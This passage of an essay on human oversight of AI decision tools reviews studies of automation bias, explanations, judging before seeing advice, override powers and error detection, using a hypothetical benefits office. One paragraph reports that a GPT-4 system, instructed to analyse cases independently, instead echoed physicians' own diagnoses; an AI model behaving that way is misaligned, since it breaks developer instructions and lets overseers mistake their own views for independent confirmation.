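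The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps revealed the bias by highlighting features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Yet clinicians who saw them did only 2.3 points better than those who didn't, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant.

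A heatmap leaves most of the interpretation to the clinician, who has to recognise that the bright area is bone, remember that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, and infer that the model is using age as a shortcut. When the study came out, Sarah Jabbour similarly said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

The study dates from 2023 and concerned image classifiers. Language models can now give their reasons in sentences, which are easier to understand, but newer experiments suggest that these explanations mainly make people more willing to agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

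If caseworkers in the benefits office behaved the same way, explanations would lead them to accept about 42 more of the 900 sound refusals, but they would still catch around 40 of the 100 wrong ones. Overall accuracy would rise, and a manager could fairly report that explanations worked, but about 60 people would still wrongly lose their benefit.

Other experiments found that explanations did not improve accuracy. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, though the explanation made them more confident. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI without improving average accuracy, and the persuasive ones also made people slower. *Which explainable AI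 methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and highlighting the relevant parts of the image raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This exception probably explains much of the pattern. A heatmap doesn't save a doctor that effort, because she has to read the X-ray anyway to verify it. A caseworker can more easily check "€18,000 ÷ 12" when it appears next to six payslips. But to check a sentence such as "income pattern inconsistent with eligibility", she would have to work out the whole claim herself.

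Some kinds of explanation also seem better than others at making people doubt an AI's decision. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong, and notes that people are more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. A flaw in a single explanation is a weaker warning. When the AI's decision was right but its explanation was faulty, most participants tried to reconcile the two.

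The experiment by Warren and colleagues bears most directly on whether to give reviewers a good explanation or good evidence. They asked 208 online workers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims each. Every verdict came with a certainty score and two source documents that opened on the same screen. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who got a written explanation used the documents less, although they went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed.

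This supports putting documents on the caseworker's screen, but it doesn't prove that documents improve decisions, because every group had them. The fluent explanation is worrying because it drew people away from the documents, and it can only prompt them to go back if its flaws show. The flaw in the AI's account of the Lahore patient was visible only to someone who knew that nobody had supplied the test. In early trial sessions, by contrast, people with unlimited time often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a time limit and changed the task to get participants to engage with its output. A caseworker with enough time might also rely on the documents and ignore the AI, which would be good for the claimant but would call into question the decision to buy the tool.

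### Judging first

A caseworker who sees "refuse" before opening the file may read it looking for reasons to refuse. The obvious remedy is to have her record her own view before the recommendation appears. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing because it makes her think about the case before accepting an answer.

Cognitive forcing has decent support. *AI Watchdog* sums up earlier work as showing that it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. Bihorac reports that a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* advises doctors to form their own assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to build that step into their software. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods all failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who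 don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

The strongest challenge to having reviewers judge before they see the AI's advice came in November 2026. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Half saw the advice before hearing each recording. The other half heard the recording and gave an answer, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The researchers told all the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then made its advice worse over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% correct to 60%, 50% and 0%.

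Accuracy fell with the tool, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who saw the advice first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who made their own judgment first.

The physicians who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's advice did not give significantly worse first answers as the AI declined. Their final answers did get significantly worse, because on balance they moved towards the bad advice. From the second block onwards, they would have done better by ignoring the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though the accuracy of those answers held up. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 reported it when asked directly.

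The trial is stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm. In the last block, the groups differed by one and a quarter recordings out of ten, but each group had 24 people, scores varied widely, and the groups did not differ significantly over the whole experiment. More than a third of the participants described as physicians were final-year medical students. The researchers also paired each sound in the last block with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so we cannot tell how much of the drop came from the AI's advice and how much from the mismatch. An AI that is always wrong is also an unusual test, because anyone who noticed could have scored 100% by reversing its advice.

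A trial with a much better tool also found no advantage in having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who worked alone first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Physicians using ordinary reference sources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

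When the physician judged first, the answer unexpectedly influenced the AI, even though the developers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering that answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had gone first. A physician who took the match as confirmation would partly have been seeing their own diagnoses repeated. Software that holds the case data can easily avoid this by producing and storing its output before anyone enters an opinion, then showing it afterwards.

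### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI Consult also lets the clinician go first. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and see patients on their own, type their notes as usual. When an officer moves on from a field such as the diagnosis or the medication list, GPT-4o reviews the notes so far. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a comment that the officer may open or ignore. A red alert appears over the screen, and the officer has to view and acknowledge it before continuing.

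*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much depended on the timing of the tool's alerts and the thresholds for triggering them. The clinics first considered running the tool only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting them. Officers also started ignoring red alerts when there were too many, so the team became less strict about missing details of the patient's history but kept a red alert for missing vital signs.

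The paper, whose authors include staff of Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. During the study, the share of visits with a red alert on the officer's first attempt fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, which suggests that officers learned from it.

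The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients. Michigan Public carried a report on one officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her hear a whoosh in an infant's heart that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The trial's expert panel also found that documented care was better in the group with the tool, where the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

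The effect on patients was less clear. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest improvement. Most patients in primary care recover regardless of how good their notes are, so any benefit is hard to detect.

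### Why the results differ

The Nairobi studies compared a tool with no tool, so they can't show whether officers would have done better or worse if they had seen its advice first. They do suggest conditions under which a second opinion is useful to someone who has already formed a view.

One is that the advice is good. Judging first gives a person a view to compare with the tool's, but she must still decide which to believe, and the heart-sound physicians often chose badly. In Nairobi, where most red alerts were sound, the worse mistake was to dismiss them. Requiring a first judgment might encourage that mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* cautions that mandatory checks can become a formality or make people hold more firmly to a mistaken first view.

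The other is whether the advice points to something the person can check, and I expect this to matter more in an office. The heart-sound AI output only "normal" or "abnormal", and a physician who disagreed could only replay the same recording. An alert about missing vital signs prompts an officer to take them, and the new measurements can settle the matter without anyone deciding whether to trust the machine.

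A side-by-side comparison may therefore be more useful than a strict order. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

For the benefits office, this suggests a screen that opens with the documents and the legal test, while the tool's stored output stays hidden. After the caseworker enters a provisional answer and the fact it is based on, the screen shows the tool's recommendation and its factors next to the same documents. If the two answers agree, she decides the claim. Otherwise, she names the document that settles the point or asks the claimant for one that would.

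At two minutes a claim, the extra step would add about 33 hours a month to the 250 that the 1,000 refusals already take. The heart-sound trial gives no assurance that the step will make her decisions more accurate, but the step does give the office a record of what she thought before the tool could influence her. If her first answers are better than her final ones, the office will know that the tool is making her decisions worse.

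In the warehouse worker's case, the caseworker writes "entitled: job ended 30 June" and the tool recommends refusal based on an average of €1,500 a month. The employer's letter and the six payslips show which is right.

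## The power to reject, change, reverse or stop

The employer's letter and the payslips give the caseworker good reason to think the tool is wrong about the warehouse worker. What she can do depends on the office's software and managers, and on whether the refusal has already gone out. A person may need four separate powers: to disregard an output, to replace it, to reverse a decision already in effect, and to stop the tool. The AI Act's article on oversight mentions all four, and each requires something different from the software, although people tend to call any correction an "override".

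Disregarding an output means deciding the case as if the tool had produced nothing. A caseworker might do this for every self-employed claimant because she knows the tool is often wrong about them, and she might still refuse some of their claims. The software has to let her finish a file without a recommendation. It should also keep the score out of the file she passes on. If "83: refuse" stays on the front page, the colleague who handles the appeal may give weight to a score she disregarded.

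To replace an output, a caseworker needs a decision field that accepts every outcome the law allows. A form that offers only "accept" and "reject" cannot record a smaller award or a request for another document. The payment system must also read the caseworker's field, not the tool's. If the tool recalculates every claim overnight and writes to the same field, it will change her "entitled" back to "refuse" without anyone having decided to do so.

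### Reversing one refusal

Suppose the caseworker is in a hurry and accepts the recommendation on 20 January. Two months later the warehouse worker sends bank statements that show no wages since July, and the caseworker sees the mistake.

By then the refusal has had further effects. The office had given the woman a €300 advance while she waited. The refusal turned it into a debt, which has gone to a collection agency. The city's housing department, which receives the office's decisions every week, has turned down her request for a lower rent. The tool's supplier has added the case to its training data as an example of a correct refusal.

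Restoring the woman's record as it stood in January would bring back her old address, because she moved house in February. The office needs a dated history of each entry so that staff can change the decision without altering the rest of the record. The caseworker enters "entitled from 1 January", and the refusal stays in the history, marked as wrong. At €700 a month, the office owes her €2,100 for January to March. It subtracts the advance, pays her €1,800 and cancels the debt.

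The office checks a log of outgoing data to see who received the refusal. It sends a correction to the collection agency, the housing department and the supplier, and asks each to confirm that it has changed its records. It also writes to the woman to explain that the refusal was wrong, what she will receive, which organisations it has informed and how she can claim for losses such as a late-rent fee. Someone must then deal with the cause, because the tool still has a figure of €18,000 and no end date for the job, and could recommend stopping the benefit at the next review.

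In October 2024 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, moved its border watchlists to a new system called Helios without planning for corrections. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). In Helios, only the owner of the original data could amend a record, and the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to report a mistake. It had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to say whose record was wrong. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the records.

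The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says the first temporary reporting system began in October 2025, a year after the launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Some people had been held for extra checks because their records were wrong. An officer who recognised an error could let the traveller through, but had no reliable way to stop the same record from causing trouble on the next trip. Helios stores records and does not recommend decisions, but the same problem can arise in systems that do.

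### Stopping the tool

The overseer usually decides whether to stop a tool, but caseworkers need a quick way to request a stop. In the benefits office, a safe stop ends new recommendations and automatic approvals, withdraws recommendations waiting in unopened files, and lets existing payments continue. The stop has to cover every process that uses the tool's output. Australia's 2024 pause on automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments failed to do this because it missed a related provision.

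The office also has to carry on without the tool. If the tool had been approving 6,000 routine claims a month automatically, staff would need 1,500 extra hours a month to decide them by hand, or about ten more full-time employees. Without them, thousands of claims would pile up in the first month, so a manager will hesitate to stop the tool even if it is making serious mistakes. Withdrawing it for one group is much easier. If 400 of the claims came from self-employed people, deciding those by hand would take only 100 hours.

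Staff also have to remember how to do the work. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, recalls the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation can make the tasks it leaves to people harder. The more reliable an autopilot becomes, the less prepared the pilot may be for its rare failures. Caseworkers who decide a few claims each month without the tool would stay in practice, and the office would learn how long the manual process takes.

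### Why staff leave the power unused

A person can have formal authority over a decision but little practical ability to change it. Guillaud retells a story from the legal scholar Antonio Aloisi, who was waiting for a flight that the airline's software had overbooked. Staff were there to sort out the problem, but the two remaining seats went to the first two people on the standby list, regardless of anyone else's circumstances. The employees could explain the procedure but could not depart from it.

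Elsewhere staff may depart from the tool, but doing so is slow. Suppose a caseworker works seven and a half hours a day and has a daily target of 42 refusal files. Agreeing with the tool takes her ten minutes a file, but disagreeing takes 25 because she has to telephone the claimant and write out her reasons. Agreeing with all 42 recommendations would take seven hours, leaving her enough time to disagree with only two. If about four are wrong, she cannot correct them all and still meet her target, even if she spots every one.

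The Home Office's tool for Identifying and Prioritising Immigration Cases (IPIC) has become the standard example of a system that makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year on freedom of information requests before the department released redacted user guides and other documents. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance. Privacy International fears that officials with backlogs and demanding targets will accept recommendations because it is less work.

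ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's account of IPIC, given in a dispute over its redactions. The department said that IPIC uses rules rather than a trained model, and that it suggests which case a caseworker should take up next, not whether to grant or refuse an application. The department also said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. The Commissioner accepted this account and allowed the redactions. Privacy International reads the training materials as evidence of wider use, including in deportations and the conditions of immigration bail, but the Commissioner disagreed. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, describes IPIC as opaque.

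The department's reply is a good answer to the charge that IPIC acts automatically, but a weaker one to the concern that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. Having no target for acceptances doesn't help an official under pressure to get through cases, and the second step in the casework system could be as routine as the first. The published documents don't establish how often officials reject a recommendation, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra work matters. It is sensible to ask officials to explain rejections, because the explanations show the people who write the rules where the rules fail. But without reasons for at least a sample of acceptances too, the Home Office can't tell whether an official considered the case or accepted the recommendation without thinking about it.

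The benefits office's two-step screen avoids most of this imbalance. Everyone gives a reason before seeing the recommendation, so anyone who disagrees with it has already written most of their explanation.

### Blame and supervisors

Following a tool's recommendation can also protect the person who decides from blame. If a caseworker overrules a recommendation to refuse a claim and the claimant turns out to have hidden income, she will be blamed for the overpayment. She can defend a bad decision more easily if she can say she followed the tool.

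Judges deciding bail in Kentucky received computer predictions of a defendant's risk, and later recommendations as well. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding the recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. The economist Alex Albright compared cases with and without recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The judges already had the risk score, so the recommendation should have made little difference if they had only wanted information. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

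Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more without making its use more effective.

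Supervisors can add to the pressure. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised US immigration officers on whether to detain or release people. After the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain. If they had been judging each case independently, they should have begun to disagree with the tool far more often, unless the people in custody had changed just as abruptly. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release, which cancelled out part of the small increase in overrides.

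A supervisor's approval can catch careless overrides, but requiring it only when workers disagree with the tool, as CSG proposed in Michigan, makes agreeing easier. Many workers in the Allegheny County child-welfare office still disagreed under such a rule.

### Allegheny County

People in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call a hotline when they suspect child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, the workers have had a tool that uses public records to estimate the chance that officials will later remove a child from home and the chance of another report. It turns these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score for any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

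A software fault then created an accidental test. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could miss a family's history and show the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did. Their data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

The tool influenced which reports the workers investigated, but they did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, probably because the county could not afford more, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose corrected scores warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Yet they investigated only 66% of the cases that actually displayed the label. In about a third of those cases, a worker and a supervisor agreed not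 to investigate.

The workers also corrected for the fault, particularly when it made a family look safer than the records suggested. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Later visits supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

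The workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. When a case was given the mandatory label by mistake, they still investigated 57% of the time, only nine percentage points less than for all cases with the label. Some of those reports may have deserved a visit because of what the caller said, but an unnecessary investigation is a serious intrusion for a family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did as well as they did because they could hear the allegation and look up the original records, where the missing history was still correct, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. New recruits who have never worked without a score might do worse. The tool did not explain its scores. A list of factors might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

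The study is good evidence that trained people can catch a calculation error when they have access to the right data, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that works. An "error" in this study was a difference between the displayed score and the score the same model should have produced. A worker who read the full records could therefore bring her decision closer to the correct score without knowing anything the model could not use.

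### Judges who depart from the score

Bail is a harder test because nobody can look up the right answer. A judge has to predict whether a defendant will commit misconduct if released before trial. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether that prediction was right, so a simple comparison of outcomes would leave out everyone the judge detained.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed statistical methods to deal with these missing outcomes. They then compared the predictions of judges in a US city with the algorithm's in the cases where the judges overrode it. They found that 90% of the judges predicted no better than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

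Overrides that are no better than random will mostly be mistakes if the tool is usually right. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers picked 100 of the 1,000 recommended refusals at random and approved those claims. On average, they would pay ten people who were entitled to the money and 90 who were not. Caseworkers with useful knowledge might also overturn 100 refusals, but correctly pay 60 people and wrongly pay 40. Both groups would override 10% of the recommended refusals, so an override rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of a review.

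Judges may also depart from the score more readily for some defendants than for others. An earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2023), found that judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, so lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Allegheny and found none. After the tool was introduced, the rate of investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

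### Alerts that people dismiss

In hospitals, the usual complaint is that staff overrule the software too often. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, such as warnings that two medicines interact. Clinical officers in Nairobi likewise did not fully follow most of AI Consult's serious alerts, although most of the advice was sound.

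Part of the explanation is alert fatigue, which resembles approval fatigue except that people dismiss the prompts instead of accepting them. Dismissing them can be a reasonable response to a bad system. Suppose a doctor sees 100 warnings a day, five of them important, and needs 30 seconds to read each one, or 50 minutes for them all. If she has time for only 20, chosen roughly at random, she will on average catch one of the five. If the hospital removes the 70 least useful warnings and loses one important warning, she can read the remaining 30 in 15 minutes and catch four. The Nairobi clinics made a similar choice when they cut back their red alerts.

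The contrast with the benefits office has more to do with software design than with doctors being more independent than caseworkers. A doctor can usually dismiss a warning with one click and carry on, while acting on it means changing the prescription. In an office that demands reasons only for disagreement, the caseworker's easiest choice is to agree. The same tired person could therefore dismiss warnings in the hospital but accept recommendations in the office. A designer who wants better decisions has to consider which answer takes less effort and which mistake does more harm.

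### Knowledge, noise and bias

Supporters of a strong override power can point to Allegheny, where full automation would have let every false zero determine who received a visit. Software faults are common, and people also hear and see things that are not in any database. Critics can point to the judges, most of whom made their decisions worse by departing from the algorithm. In their view, each override can bring back the inconsistency and prejudice that the tool was meant to reduce.

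The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the errors were different. The Allegheny workers could compare a score with records of what had happened, while the judges had to predict better than a statistical model, and people are usually bad at forecasting. The warehouse worker's income can also be checked against records, since a letter and six payslips settle it. Whether a claimant is likely to commit fraud next year is a forecast, as in the bail cases, so a caseworker's feeling about it deserves much less trust.

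People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. A judge might release a high-risk defendant because he is the only carer for a small child. If the defendant then fails to appear in court, the judge has predicted misconduct less accurately than the algorithm, but prediction may not have been the judge's only aim. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about child welfare, where the score is one consideration alongside the allegation, recent investigations and available resources. This defence protects a judge who can name the other consideration, but it is weak when the judge's overrides follow no pattern or vary with the defendant's race.

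### Making overrides better

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema that night. People who know that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, but Meehl worried that people would find such exceptions everywhere. An office can apply his test by asking which fact justifies an override and whether the tool already had it. "The job ended on 30 June", with the employer's letter attached, would justify an override, while an impression such as "She doesn't seem honest" would not.

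A good screen can show caseworkers such facts. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, includes a picture of the screen its workers used. The screen displays the highest risk score among the children in a report, then each child's own score, beside a chart of how often children with each score enter foster care within two years. A worker can see that the score concerns removal from home, not present danger, and that the highest score may belong to only one of three children. Either fact could be a good reason to depart from that score.

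Feedback would help too. A caseworker who overturns a refusal seldom learns whether she was right, and one who wrongly confirms a refusal may hear about it only if the claimant appeals. The office could recheck a sample of both kinds of decision three months later, when bank statements and tax records have arrived, and send the results to the caseworkers who made them. If it also investigated wrongful agreements with the tool as seriously as wrongful overrides, caseworkers would no longer be safer following the tool.

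It would be hard to reserve the power to override for people who use it well, as 10% of the judges did, because an office can't easily identify them. Suppose a caseworker overrides the tool 120 times a year and has an even chance of being right each time. By luck alone, her success rate for the year could easily fall anywhere between 41% and 59%. An office that ranked its staff after only a few months would mostly reward luck. It would do better to let every caseworker override the tool and to send doubtful forecasts to a second caseworker who has seen neither the tool's answer nor the first caseworker's.

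The best remedy for recurring errors is to repair the tool. Suppose 30 of the 100 wrong refusals each month involve people whose income changed during the year. If caseworkers catch 24 of them, the other six people lose their benefit each month, or 72 a year. Staff may also trust the whole tool less, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake. The caseworkers' written reasons would show the overseer that they keep relying on the same employer's letters to decide these claims. Once the tool uses the date on which a job ended, it should stop making most of those 30 wrong recommendations.

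## How well people catch a tool's errors

The assumption that caseworkers would catch 24 of 30 wrong refusals, or 80%, was generous. In experiments where researchers know which outputs are wrong, the detection rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that people correct, has typically been between a fifth and two-thirds. A reviewer could reach 100% by overturning every output, so the detection rate means little without the false override rate, which is the share of the tool's right outputs that reviewers overturn.

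### Errors that researchers planted

The Lahore patient's invented muscle test came from a randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

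Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice that contained errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages understate the harm, because three of the six suggestions in the flawed set were sound. If the second group did as well as the first on those three cases, it scored about 62% on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

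The trial compared bad advice with good advice. It had no group without AI or without the course, so we can't tell whether the physicians would have done better alone or whether the course helped. The trial was also small, and it used a tool that was wrong half the time, which is much worse than anything a hospital should buy.

Experience helps people catch a tool's errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 20%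 correctly and the very experienced ones 46%.

Other doctors have resisted bad advice better. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. The contrast with the radiologists suggests that resistance depends on the kind of case and the kind of advice as well as on seniority.

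Warnings about individual cases may help people catch a tool's errors. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* reports that review articles mostly recommend remedies for bias without assessing how well they work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians, who worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained three planted errors. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a red, amber or green light. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

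That is encouraging, but the three models were looking for errors that people had inserted. A language model's own mistakes may be harder for other models to detect, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. In the benefits office, a second model that also averaged annual income would approve the decision to refuse the warehouse worker.

### Errors that outcomes should have exposed

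Feedback on past decisions is one of the more promising ways to improve overrides, but people may learn little from it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 223 people who said they were physicians, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific.

The 105 participants in the first experiment treated imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

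Participants gave the drug to 89% of the imaginary patients labelled "high" and 56% of those labelled "low". They later rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. Each participant left about ten more "low" patients untreated than "high" ones, and about five of those ten failed to recover as a result.

In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 participants still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

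The participants' own choices made the error hard to see. Someone who treats 23 or 24 of the 30 "high" patients sees about 16 of them recover, has only six or seven untreated patients for comparison, and has to keep the tallies in her head. An office that refuses almost everyone its tool flags has the same difficulty. Caseworkers would probably learn more from a monthly count of wrong refusals by type of claimant than from hearing about cases one at a time.

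Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels could have been sensible. The participants knew nothing else about the patients, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. Doctors normally have a patient's history and some knowledge of the disease. The experiments also had no comparison with labels from a human expert. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that were not presented as an AI's, so the labels themselves may cause the mistake as much as the belief that an AI produced them.

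In the first experiment, participants who rated the AI as more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, followed the labels no more closely than the others did. An office therefore can't assume that hiring people who are sceptical of AI will prevent deference to the labels.

### Knees and skin

People can also work well with a tool. In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals twice checked the same 200 knees for a torn ligament, at least two weeks apart. In one round they saw an AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and in the other they worked alone. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with the AI.

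With the AI, the clinicians made 290 mistakes in 8,000 diagnoses. In 132 of those mistakes (45.5%), a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The researchers attributed all 132 to automation bias. That is probably too many, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In about 60 other diagnoses, for example, clinicians went from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong. The AI helped far more often than it misled. In 833 cases, it was right and a clinician corrected a mistake. Still, the clinicians judged its influence poorly, and all 20 whom the researchers interviewed denied that it had misled them.

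Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain with a different kind of tool in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

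Both tools helped, but the counts show that people reviewed the tools' output very differently in the two experiments. The tools' own accuracy and the last two rows of the table can be calculated from those counts.

| | Knee scans | Skin questions (Chanda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.2% right | 70.8% right |
| Tool alone | 90.9% right | 87.5% right |
| People with the tool | 96.4% right | 82.6% right |
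| Detection rate | 67% | 34% |
| False override rate | 0.7% | 10% |

If the caseworkers in the benefits office matched the knee clinicians, they would correct 67 of the 100 wrong refusals and wrongly approve about six of the other 900 claims. The office would make 39 mistakes, compared with 100 if it followed the tool every time. If the caseworkers matched the skin physicians, they would correct 34 wrong refusals but wrongly approve 94 claims. The office would then make 160 mistakes, more than the tool would make alone. An office might accept that if it thinks a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful payment, but it should make that choice knowingly.

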